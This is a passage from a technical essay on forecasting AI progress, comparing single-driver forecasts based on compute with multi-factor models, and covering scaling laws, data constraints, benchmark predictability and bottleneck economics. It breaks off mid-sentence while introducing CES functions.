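# Forecasting AI Progress from One Driver or from Many

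## What a one-driver forecast of AI progress is

A forecast of AI progress estimates what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, or when they will be able to do a given thing. Many are one-driver forecasts, which rely on a single input, called the driver. The forecaster picks an input that has grown steadily for years, usually the amount of computation used to build an AI model, projects its growth, and infers how capable future AI models will be. A multi-factor model represents several inputs separately and lets them grow at different rates or affect one another.

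AI progress has more than one cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three inputs behind progress at the frontier (the most capable models of the day): compute (the computing resources used to develop and run AI), algorithmic advances, and data. The list could also include the researchers who find the advances and the AI systems that now help them. A one-driver forecast models only one of these causes and leaves out the rest, so that the forecaster has only one growth rate to get right.

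### The three steps

The forecaster first projects the driver. If the compute used for the largest models quadruples every year, it will be 16 times today's level in two years. The forecaster then maps the driver to a capability, using a formula or sometimes only judgement to estimate what a model with 16 times the compute could do. Finally, the forecaster calculates either the capability at a chosen date or the date when a model will reach a chosen capability.

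*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, also divides the problem into how much compute will exist when and what that compute will translate into. It considers the first part more tractable, because compute has grown fairly steadily for a decade or longer, and the second hard to answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, similarly criticises forecasters who take the computing capacity of the human brain as their target, because they assume that this much compute yields human-level AI without having demonstrated it.

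More elaborate forecasts often keep this structure. In the *Direct approach interactive model* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the user sets investment in training, the price-performance of hardware, algorithmic progress, and the compute that "transformative" AI (AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution) would require. The model projects the driver from the first three settings and uses the fourth as the mapping. It then gives the probability, for each year, that somebody trains such a system.

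### What a forecaster can follow

The most concrete driver to choose is a physical input such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Training compute excludes inference compute, which is used to run a model after it has been trained. Letting a model reason about a mathematics problem for an hour instead of a minute uses far more inference compute but no extra training compute.

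A physical driver is attractive because it is based on things people can count, such as chips and dollars. But, as Sarma and colleagues note, the amount of input does not determine capability. Two developers can use the same amount of compute and get quite different models, partly because one has better methods.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how efficiently the methods use training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. In the paper's example, the compute needed to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency on that measure rose by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Researchers' usual measures of algorithmic efficiency also include gains from better data.

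Effective compute is a composite driver, equal to training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. A run with four times last year's compute and methods three times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth of 1.5 times from cheaper hardware, 2.5 times from larger spending and 3 times from better algorithms to get 11.25 times a year, which they round down to 10. A forecast based on effective compute still has a single driver, because the forecaster combines these causes into one number and predicts capability from that number alone. The forecaster therefore assumes that methods ten times as efficient raise capability exactly as much as ten times the compute.

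The simplest driver to use is the date. The forecaster plots a measure of capability against it, fits a line and extends that line. The date is a proxy for compute, methods, data, researchers and whatever else has been changing over time, and does not itself cause progress. Two measures of capability are common in these forecasts.

The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It times human experts on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, runs each AI on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, had a horizon of about 2 hours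 17 minutes. That is how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 worked, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% rate describes tasks of that length as a group, not each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

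The other is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, a single score estimated from results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful. When the index was launched, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so the 20-point gap between those two models would correspond to about four doublings.

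A post from early 2026 by a METR researcher, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, contains a simple calendar forecast. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Two doublings would give 20 hours, so the trend implied somewhat less than that by the end of the year. A month after making forecasts for 2026, the author thought they were much too conservative. In May, METR added a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

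Calendar forecasts need no theory of what causes progress, which is also their flaw. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They extrapolate their capability scores three years ahead and call the result naive because it does not account for what drives the trend.

### A worked example

Suppose a milestone needs 100 times the compute of today's largest training run, using today's methods, and that compute grows four times a year. The wait *t* is the solution of 4<sup>*t*</sup> = 100, or

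*t* = ln 100 / ln 4 ≈ 3.3 years.

If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12 a year, and the wait falls to ln 100 / ln 12, or about 1.9 years. The forecast that left out efficiency was therefore almost a year and a half too late.

The size of that error depends on how fast efficiency grows, and researchers disagree widely about that. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. At the top of that range, the milestone is ten months away. The compute requirement might also be wrong, so the table shows the wait if the milestone needs 1,000 times today's compute instead of 100.

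| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait if the milestone needs 100× | Wait if it needs 1,000× |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 3× | 1.9 years | 2.8 years |
| 60× | 0.8 years | 1.3 years |

A tenfold error in the estimated compute requirement shifts the forecast date by 1.7 years when only compute grows, and by about eleven months when efficiency also triples each year. When growth is fast, a forecaster can be badly wrong about how much compute a capability needs and still be close on the date, provided the growth rate is right and holds.

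The words "using today's methods" matter because a figure of 100 taken from a line fitted through past models would already include some of the efficiency gain. The developers of those models were improving their methods all along, so multiplying by three would count part of the gain twice.

### Four meanings of "dominant"

The usual defence of a one-driver forecast is that its driver dominates the others. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page opens with the sentence "The story of AI progress is dominated by scale." People who agree may mean quite different things by "dominated", and one of those meanings relies on the concept of elasticity. The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If one percent more compute raises a score by 0.3%, the elasticity is 0.3. In a formula that multiplies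 powers of the inputs, each input's elasticity is its exponent.

Take an invented industry in which a model's capability is proportional to

compute<sup>0.3</sup> × data quality<sup>0.6</sup> × technique<sup>0.4</sup>.

"The dominant factor" could then mean any of the following.

- The largest contribution to past growth. Over five years compute has grown 100-fold, which multiplied capability by about four. Data quality has doubled, which multiplied it by 1.5, and average technique has not moved. Compute dominated.
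- The highest elasticity. A one percent improvement in data quality does twice as much as one percent more compute, so the answer is data.
- The largest share of the differences between models. This year's developers all happen to use the same compute and the same data, but the best has ten times the technique of the worst and a model 2.5 times as capable. Technique accounts for the entire gap.
- The binding bottleneck, the scarce input that stops growth in the others from paying off. Developers have the money for ten times as many chips, and the grid has no power to run them. Electricity is the constraint, and it does not even appear in the formula.

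Real data produce the same sort of disagreement. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier, but only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models. Both figures come from the same regression, in which ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%. The top model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, which outweighed the other factors at the frontier. Lower down, many models differed for reasons that had little to do with compute, such as who built them.

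In AI research also, the input with the higher elasticity doesn't always contribute more to progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>, where the labour may be human or AI and the compute runs experiments. Labour has the higher elasticity, but if compute quadruples while labour doubles, compute multiplies progress by 1.9 and labour by only 1.5. The size of each contribution is also disputed. METR had attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in research at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to AI. Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and that counting this extra compute separately brings AI's share below half.

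Bottlenecks are harder to see in past data because an input shows little sign of being one until it runs short. Cunningham and colleagues stress that elasticities need not stay constant. When two inputs are strong complements, a shortage of one reduces how much adding more of the other raises output. In the extreme case, where output depends only on the scarcest input, that input is the bottleneck and the only one with an elasticity above zero, so two of the four meanings apply to the same input.

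A one-driver forecast doesn't need all four. It can work even if its driver has a modest elasticity and explains little of why one company's models differ from another's. But it needs the driver's past relation to capability to continue, and a large contribution to past growth is only indirect evidence that it will. The bottleneck is the more direct threat, because it can end a trend that has held for a decade.

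### How wrong a forecast can be and still be useful

Suppose a forecaster assumes that effective compute will grow 4 times a year, and it actually grows 12 times. The forecast growth rate is too low by a factor of three. The forecast date for 100-fold growth is about a year and a half too late, an error many planners would accept. The forecast level after five years is too low by a factor of 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243. All three errors come from the same wrong assumption, and whether the forecast was a decent approximation depends on which of the three numbers someone intended to use.

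A regulator who sets a limit on training compute has to get the level right. *The Closing Window* points out that the limit has to come down as methods improve, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency triples each year, a limit that is right today will be nine times too high in two years. If efficiency grows 60-fold each year, it will be 3,600 times too high. An order-of-magnitude forecast is of little use for setting such a limit, but it may be adequate for a government deciding whether to plan for powerful AI this decade or in the middle of the century.

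The forecast's target matters too. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. They suggest that safety and security measures should respond to the first, while labour and education policy can wait for evidence of the last. An error of 18 months is therefore much more serious for a developer preparing safeguards for its next model than for a ministry planning how to retrain workers. Sarma and colleagues also argue that forecasts are more useful when they answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment policy.

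A forecast that only extends the time-horizon trend by date has no term to change if compute growth slows, however well it has tracked the past. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) observe that METR's time horizon and training compute have both grown exponentially since 2019, and that compute may not keep its pace through 2030. They therefore model the time horizon as a function of compute and algorithms.

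## How training compute is turned into a capability prediction

Forecasters usually turn projected training compute into a capability prediction in two stages. They first use a scaling law, a fitted formula linking a model's prediction error to its size, data or training compute, to estimate a future model's error. They then use a second fit to convert that error into a score on some task. Scaling laws have held up well under controlled conditions, but the conversion into task scores, which capability forecasts also depend on, is much less reliable.

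A language model learns by assigning probabilities to the next token in a text, and researchers call its prediction error the loss. The loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of *e*<sup>−2</sup>, or about 14%, for the right token. The loss matters little in itself, but it changes smoothly as models grow, while task scores often do not.

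### The first scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, varied model size, data and compute, and found that loss fell as a power of each over several orders of magnitude. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. They noted that each power law holds only while neither of the other two inputs is a bottleneck.

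Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a developer with ten times the compute should build a model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the difference partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly a model's adjustments shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for all their runs, which made training on less data look less effective than it was.

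Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions, more than 7 points above Gopher. A forecast based on compute alone would have predicted the same score for both models.

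### How two variables become one

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted has separate terms for model size and data:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> is the loss added by having a finite model, and *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup> is the loss added by having finite data. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss.

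Compute enters through the rule of thumb *C* ≈ 6*ND*. Once a developer has a budget *C*, choosing *N* also fixes *D*. Making the model one percent larger means using about one percent less data, which lowers the size penalty by *a* percent of itself and raises the data penalty by *b* percent of itself. At the best split these two changes cancel:

*a* × *A*/*N*<sup>*a*</sup> = *b* × *B*/*D*<sup>*b*</sup>

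So the two penalties stand in the same ratio at every budget. For that to remain true as *C* grows, *N* has to grow as *C*<sup>*b*/(*a*+*b*)</sup> and *D* as *C*<sup>*a*/(*a*+*b*)</sup>. Substituting these back into the formula gives

*L* = *E* + *K* × *C*<sup>−*ab*/(*a*+*b*)</sup>

where *K* is a constant. Model size and data have disappeared, and compute alone determines the loss. This is the main theoretical justification for using training compute as a single driver.

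The constants come from a replication by Epoch AI. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a chart in the Chinchilla paper and refitted the formula. The published constants had implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. It turned out that the original team's optimiser had stopped too early. The new fit, which agrees with the ratio of 20, is

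*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/*D*<sup>0.3658</sup>

The exponent on compute is therefore 0.3478 × 0.3658 / (0.3478 + 0.3658), or about 0.18. Since 10<sup>−0.18</sup> is about 0.66, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. Halving the reducible loss takes roughly 49 times the compute. The table applies the formula to three budgets, each with the best split.

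| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 74 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.156 | 1.973 |
| 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 240 billion | 4.2 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 |
| 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 780 billion | 13 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 |

Total loss falls by less than 3% at each step, because most of it is the floor *E*. The standard error on *E* is 0.03, which is over 40% of the reducible loss in the bottom row. All three rows lie far beyond the original experiments, which went up to around 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The slope is less sensitive. With the original team's constants, the exponent is 0.155, and ten times the compute removes 30% of the reducible loss instead of 34%. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the advice on splitting compute also holds under various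 perturbations of the method.

### When developers leave the optimal split

Developers often deliberately depart from the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. A smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company that expects heavy use has reason to train one for much longer. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter.

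That run took about 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The refitted formula gives it a reducible loss of 0.20, whereas an optimal split of the same compute would give 0.15. A model with 34 billion parameters could have reached 0.20 with less than a fifth of the training compute, though it would take about four times as much compute to run. These figures are rough because the formula was never fitted to models so far from the optimal split. But a forecaster who fed Llama 3 8B's training compute into the one-variable law would clearly overestimate the model's performance.

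This error need not distort a forecast of the trend. Suppose every developer uses the same number of tokens per parameter, whether 20 or 2,000. Parameters and tokens then both grow as the square root of compute, so the size penalty falls as *C*<sup>−0.174</sup> and the data penalty as *C*<sup>−0.183</sup>. Their sum falls at almost the same rate as at the optimum, but from a higher starting point. The one-variable law therefore depends more on developers keeping the ratio stable than on their choosing the best ratio. The ratio has not been very stable. GPT-3, from 2020, had fewer than two tokens per parameter.

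### When data runs short

A shortage of fresh text is more serious because it changes the slope. If the 1.4 trillion tokens used for the 74-billion-parameter model in the table were all the text there is, putting ten times the compute into a larger model would cut reducible loss by 28%, compared with the 34% that the one-variable law predicts. A hundred times the compute would cut it by 41% instead of 56%, and no amount of compute could cut it by more than 51%. A forecaster who tested the law only on the first tenfold increase would probably keep using it, because the gap there is small.

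Developers can also reuse text. The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model trains on each token only once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much repeated tokens help. Training for up to four epochs (passes through the data) worked nearly as well as training on the same amount of new text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion.

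They replaced *D* in the formula with an effective amount of data. With *U* unique tokens and *R* repetitions after the first pass, it is

*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − *e*<sup>−*R*/*R*\*</sup>)

where *R*\* is about 15. After four epochs the effective data is 3.7 times the unique data, close to the full four. After 40 epochs it is only 15 times, and it can never exceed 16 times. Under this formula extra compute eventually becomes useless, though never harmful.

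In later experiments, using more compute on the same data sometimes made models worse. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, on a fixed set of 200 million tokens, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after tuning. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared some of their repeated-data runs with a single pass through the same unique text, and about a quarter of those runs ended with a higher loss than the single pass. The effective-data formula cannot represent an increase in loss from repeating data.

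In their experiments, the harm from repeating data depended on the number of extra epochs divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter, so repetition harms a larger model more when the text is the same. With a fixed corpus, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion, but it barely changed when the unique text grew along with the model. With half a billion unique tokens, they predict that loss is lowest at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs, and that any use of more compute within the range they studied makes the model worse.

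These models are tiny by current standards, and Chai and Xiong used only one training recipe. Muennighoff and colleagues also saw loss rise, but expected that suitable regularisation (techniques that discourage a model from memorising its data) could prevent it. So compute may stop helping at a different point in frontier models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) also concludes that no single epoch limit fits all models. It estimates that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters near Chinchilla's ratio, and that larger models should repeat data less. Once developers start to run out of unique text, forecasters have to consider its supply as well as compute.

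### When the data gets better

The constants in a scaling law depend on the dataset and training recipe. Better text can lower the loss at the same compute, which is one of several sources of efficiency gains between model generations. It can also change the best split of compute between model size and training data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which the optimal number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality data.

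Data quality also interacts with quantity, because a developer who filters text strictly has less of it and must repeat it sooner. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites a comparison of repeated high-quality text with fresh lower-quality text, in which the benefit of filtering depended on the total compute budget. A filter that helps a small run may therefore be too strict for a large one, so a forecaster can't treat data quality as a fixed bonus on top of compute.

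### From loss to task scores

Predicting a model's capabilities from its loss is harder than predicting its loss from training compute. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examines this harder stage using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, the researchers measured how closely a model's result tracked its training compute, and repeated the measurement at each step of the calculation that turns probabilities into a score.

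ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, illustrates the result. The calculation starts with the log-probability of the correct answer, which had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share dropped to 40% once the calculation compared the correct answer with the other options, and it fell again when the researchers scored each answer as right or wrong.

Benchmark scores are hard to predict from training compute because they also depend on the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it gives one wrong option 0.5, it answers incorrectly. A scaling law that predicts only the probability of the correct option therefore can't determine the score.

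Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often a simple law connects loss to task performance. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fell as models improved, rose and then fell, or showed no clear trend. The experimental set-up also affected the results. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean law in another's. On some tasks, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which training data looked better.

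The strongest evidence on the other side skips the loss altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments at Apple and fitted accuracy directly to compute on twelve benchmarks. Their law, after a correction for guessing, is

−log(accuracy) = *A*/*C*<sup>*α*</sup>

with its own *A* and *α* for each benchmark. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error was about 2 percentage points. Methods that went through loss had errors about three times as large, which Krajewski and colleagues attribute to mistakes in the first stage growing in the second.

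These findings conflict less than the two titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues kept the training recipe, the data mixture and the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter fixed, and they fitted the law without the runs that scored barely above chance. When they let the ratio vary, they needed *N* and *D* as separate variables again. When they trained on general web text alone, the models stayed near chance on code and mathematics regardless of compute. Their result is useful to a developer planning its next model with a familiar recipe. A forecaster of the whole field cannot hold these conditions fixed, and a 6.7-fold increase in compute takes less than a year and a half if compute quadruples every year.

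### Predicting across developers

Loss is much less useful for linking compute to capability when the models come from different developers. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss corresponds to capability across model sizes and architectures as long as the training data stays the same, but different developers use different data. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text. That ranking had a correlation of only 0.36 with the models' ranking on six hard benchmarks.

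Patel and colleagues got a correlation of 0.81 from a different measurement. They ran each model over worked solutions by stronger models and recorded how well it predicted the individual tokens, giving more weight to the informative ones. Evidently, a loss-like quantity can be very informative about capability if it is measured on relevant text. Their measurement helps a developer choose between existing models, but it is less useful for a forecast several years out, which would need a law for how the measurement grows with compute.

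The cruder option is to plot published scores against compute. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute came with a gain of about 12 points on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gain was about 17 points, with much more scatter. Newer models beat older ones with the same compute, so part of any slope fitted across several years may reflect better methods. The trends also left out many of the top models, including OpenAI's o1, because compute estimates for them were not available.

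In a larger study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of compute from the passage of time. They used results from about 7,000 models, including many variants that different developers had built from the same base model. For each amount of compute, they estimated a ceiling, the score that only 2% of models exceed. They fitted the ceiling to models from one period and checked it against models from the following quarter. On four of six benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the share of new models under the old ceiling stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, the ceiling for a given amount of compute kept rising.

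These results are reasonably good evidence that compute can predict what a well-made model can achieve, particularly on tests of knowledge. But the test was a mild one, because each check looked only one quarter ahead and covered only amounts of compute already present in the earlier data. A flat line that ignored compute had an average calibration error of 3.6%, against 2.2% for the fitted curve. The exception, mathematics, is also a problem for forecasters because reasoning training has since changed models so much in that area.

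### Why averages are easier to predict

*How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (Owen, 2024) found that average benchmark scores were easier to predict from training compute than scores on single tasks. Owen collected results for eleven model architectures spanning five orders of magnitude of training compute and tested how well a fit to smaller models predicted the performance of models with ten times the compute. The typical error was 6 percentage points for the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks. For individual tasks from the wider BIG-Bench set, it was 18 percentage points, which was still better than chance.

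If a score rises by 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, as on GPQA Diamond, and compute quadruples each year, an error of 6 points moves the forecast date by about ten months. An error of 18 points moves it by two and a half years.

Averaging helps partly because errors cancel. A model may do better than predicted on one task and worse on another, and if the errors are independent, the error of an average over *n* tasks shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. An 18-point error on each of 23 tasks would then leave an error of less than 4 points in the average. Owen's 6-point error is higher, which suggests that some errors are shared across tasks, though the two figures cover different sets of tasks.

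Averaging also smooths out sudden jumps. Suppose each of 100 tasks has its own compute threshold, below which models always fail and above which they always pass. If those thresholds are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude, the average score rises by 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster could extend that line with some confidence and still not know which task models will pass next. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI predicted the model's average result on a set of programming problems from runs with a thousandth of the compute, but results on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale.

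Adding more tasks helps predict capabilities only if the tasks differ from one another. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) found a subset of BIG-Bench that was as informative about new model families as BIG-Bench Hard but a third the size. They stressed the diversity of the subset's tasks.

Averaging does not remove every error. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts of probability between wrong answers do not cancel, because right-or-wrong scoring is not linear. A new training method that improves every mathematics task at once will also move the mathematics average as far off its trend as the typical task. And a forecaster may need a prediction for one ability rather than an average. For example, a developer deciding when to add safeguards against AI-assisted hacking needs to know when models will have that ability, and single-ability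 forecasts are the kind with the 18-point error.

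## When several factors can be treated as one

In the Chinchilla formula, model size and data can be treated as one factor, compute, because a developer chooses both from a single compute budget. Compute and better algorithms aren't linked by such a choice, but they have grown together, so forecasters who track only compute still capture much of the progress from better algorithms. Simple algebra shows when tracking only compute is good enough.

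### The omitted-factor formula

Let *Y* be a measure of capability, *C* compute and *A* algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that

log *Y* = *a* log *C* + *b* log *A*

where *a* and *b* are the elasticities. Suppose also that log *A* has risen by *d* for each unit rise in log *C*. If compute has grown 4 times a year and efficiency 3 times, *d* is ln 3 / ln 4, or 0.79. Replacing log *A* with *d* log *C* gives, apart from a constant,

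log *Y* = (*a* + *bd*) log *C*

A forecaster who fits a line to capability and compute will therefore find a slope of *a* + *bd*. Statisticians call the extra *bd* omitted-variable bias, because it makes the slope a wrong estimate of the effect of compute alone. The bias helps in a forecast because it accounts for the contribution of better algorithms without the forecaster having to measure them.

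The forecast is right as long as *d* stays the same. If *d* changes to *d*′, the forecast of log *Y* is off by *b*(*d*′ − *d*) for every unit that log *C* rises afterwards, so the error starts small and grows. For example, if *a* = *b* = 0.454 (an estimate for the time horizon discussed below), compute grows by a factor of 4 each year and efficiency grows by a factor of 3, the fitted slope is 0.81. If efficiency then starts growing by a factor of 9 each year, the horizon will be 1.6 times the forecast after one year and 4.5 times the forecast after three.

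With several omitted factors, the slope is *a* plus a *bd* term for each factor. Changes in these terms can cancel, so a forecast may stay accurate through a shortage of data because algorithms happened to improve faster at the same time. A calendar forecast has the same structure, with the date in place of compute, but it fails if all the inputs slow down together. A forecast based on compute still works in that case, because *d* is a ratio of growth rates and the ratio has not changed.

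When *d* is stable, forecasters cannot recover *a* and *b* separately from the trend. With *d* at 0.79, elasticities of 0.454 for both compute and efficiency give a slope of 0.81, but so do elasticities of 0.10 for compute and 0.90 for efficiency. Both pairs fit the past equally well, but they imply very different effects of compute.

### Prediction and intervention

That disagreement doesn't matter when forecasting what happens if things go on as they are, because the forecast depends only on the sum *a* + *bd*. But predicting what would happen if a government or a shortage cut compute requires knowing how *A* would respond, which can't be inferred from the trend.

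If efficiency stayed constant, only *a* would apply. Cutting a training run's compute to a tenth would then divide the time horizon by 10<sup>0.454</sup>, or 2.8. A forecaster using the fitted slope of 0.81 would expect the horizon to fall by a factor of 6.5.

The right figure depends on why compute and efficiency rose together. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so more compute may have led to better algorithms, in which case a lasting cut in compute would eventually slow algorithmic progress too. Alternatively, investors may have funded chips and researchers at the same time, or algorithms may have been improving anyway. Past data would look the same in all three cases.

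The effect of a cut also depends on what is cut. A legal limit on the size of training runs leaves developers free to use their chips for experiments. An export ban on chips reduces both training and experiments, and a collapse in investment would also leave developers with fewer researchers. Even if all three reduced the size of the largest training run by the same amount, their effects on capability a few years later could be quite different.

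### Factors that stay fixed and factors that catch up

Several factors can be treated as one variable when they move together or, more simply, when the omitted factor does not change. In that second case *d* is zero, the slope is *a*, and the same answer holds for prediction and intervention as long as the intervention leaves the omitted factor unchanged. Krajewski and colleagues made their accurate predictions under roughly this condition, using one training recipe throughout.

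A forecast can also safely omit a factor that varies a great deal, provided the factor quickly settles at a level that the driver determines. The classic treatment is an economics paper, Ando and Simon's *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (1961). It studies "nearly decomposable" systems, in which variables form groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. Ando and Simon found that such a system behaves like two simpler ones combined, a set of independent groups that describes the short run and a system with a single variable for each group that describes the long run.

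Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, a summary of Simon's (1962) essay of the same name, mentions his example of heat moving through an insulated building divided into rooms and cubicles. Cubicles in the same room soon reach about the same temperature, while differences between rooms last much longer. One number per room is therefore enough for someone interested in tomorrow's temperatures, but not for someone interested in the next ten minutes. In the essay itself, Simon asked what entitles scientists to treat a very complex subsystem as elementary, and remarked that careful ones "usually get away with it".

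For AI, the corresponding claim would be that algorithms adjust to the available compute within months, so a forecast looking years ahead can treat them as part of compute. Compute, algorithms and researchers do affect one another strongly, as the argument requires of variables in the same group. But Ando and Simon assumed that the links between variables stay fixed. If AI systems begin to do much of the research, those links change, and a single variable that used to represent the group well may stop doing so.

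### Bottlenecks

A strict bottleneck reduces several factors to one in a different way, by making the others irrelevant. Economists represent degrees of bottleneck with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES function:

*Y* = (*s* × *C*<sup>*r*</sup> + (1 − *s*) × *A*<sup>*r*</sup>)<sup>1/*r*</sup>

Here *s* is a weight between 0 and 1, and *r* determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − *r*), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. As *r* approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the function becomes *C*<sup>*s*</sup> × *A*<sup>1−*s*</sup>, which has the constant elasticities assumed so far. As σ approaches 0, output approaches the smaller input.

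In between, the elasticities move. The elasticity of output with respect to compute is

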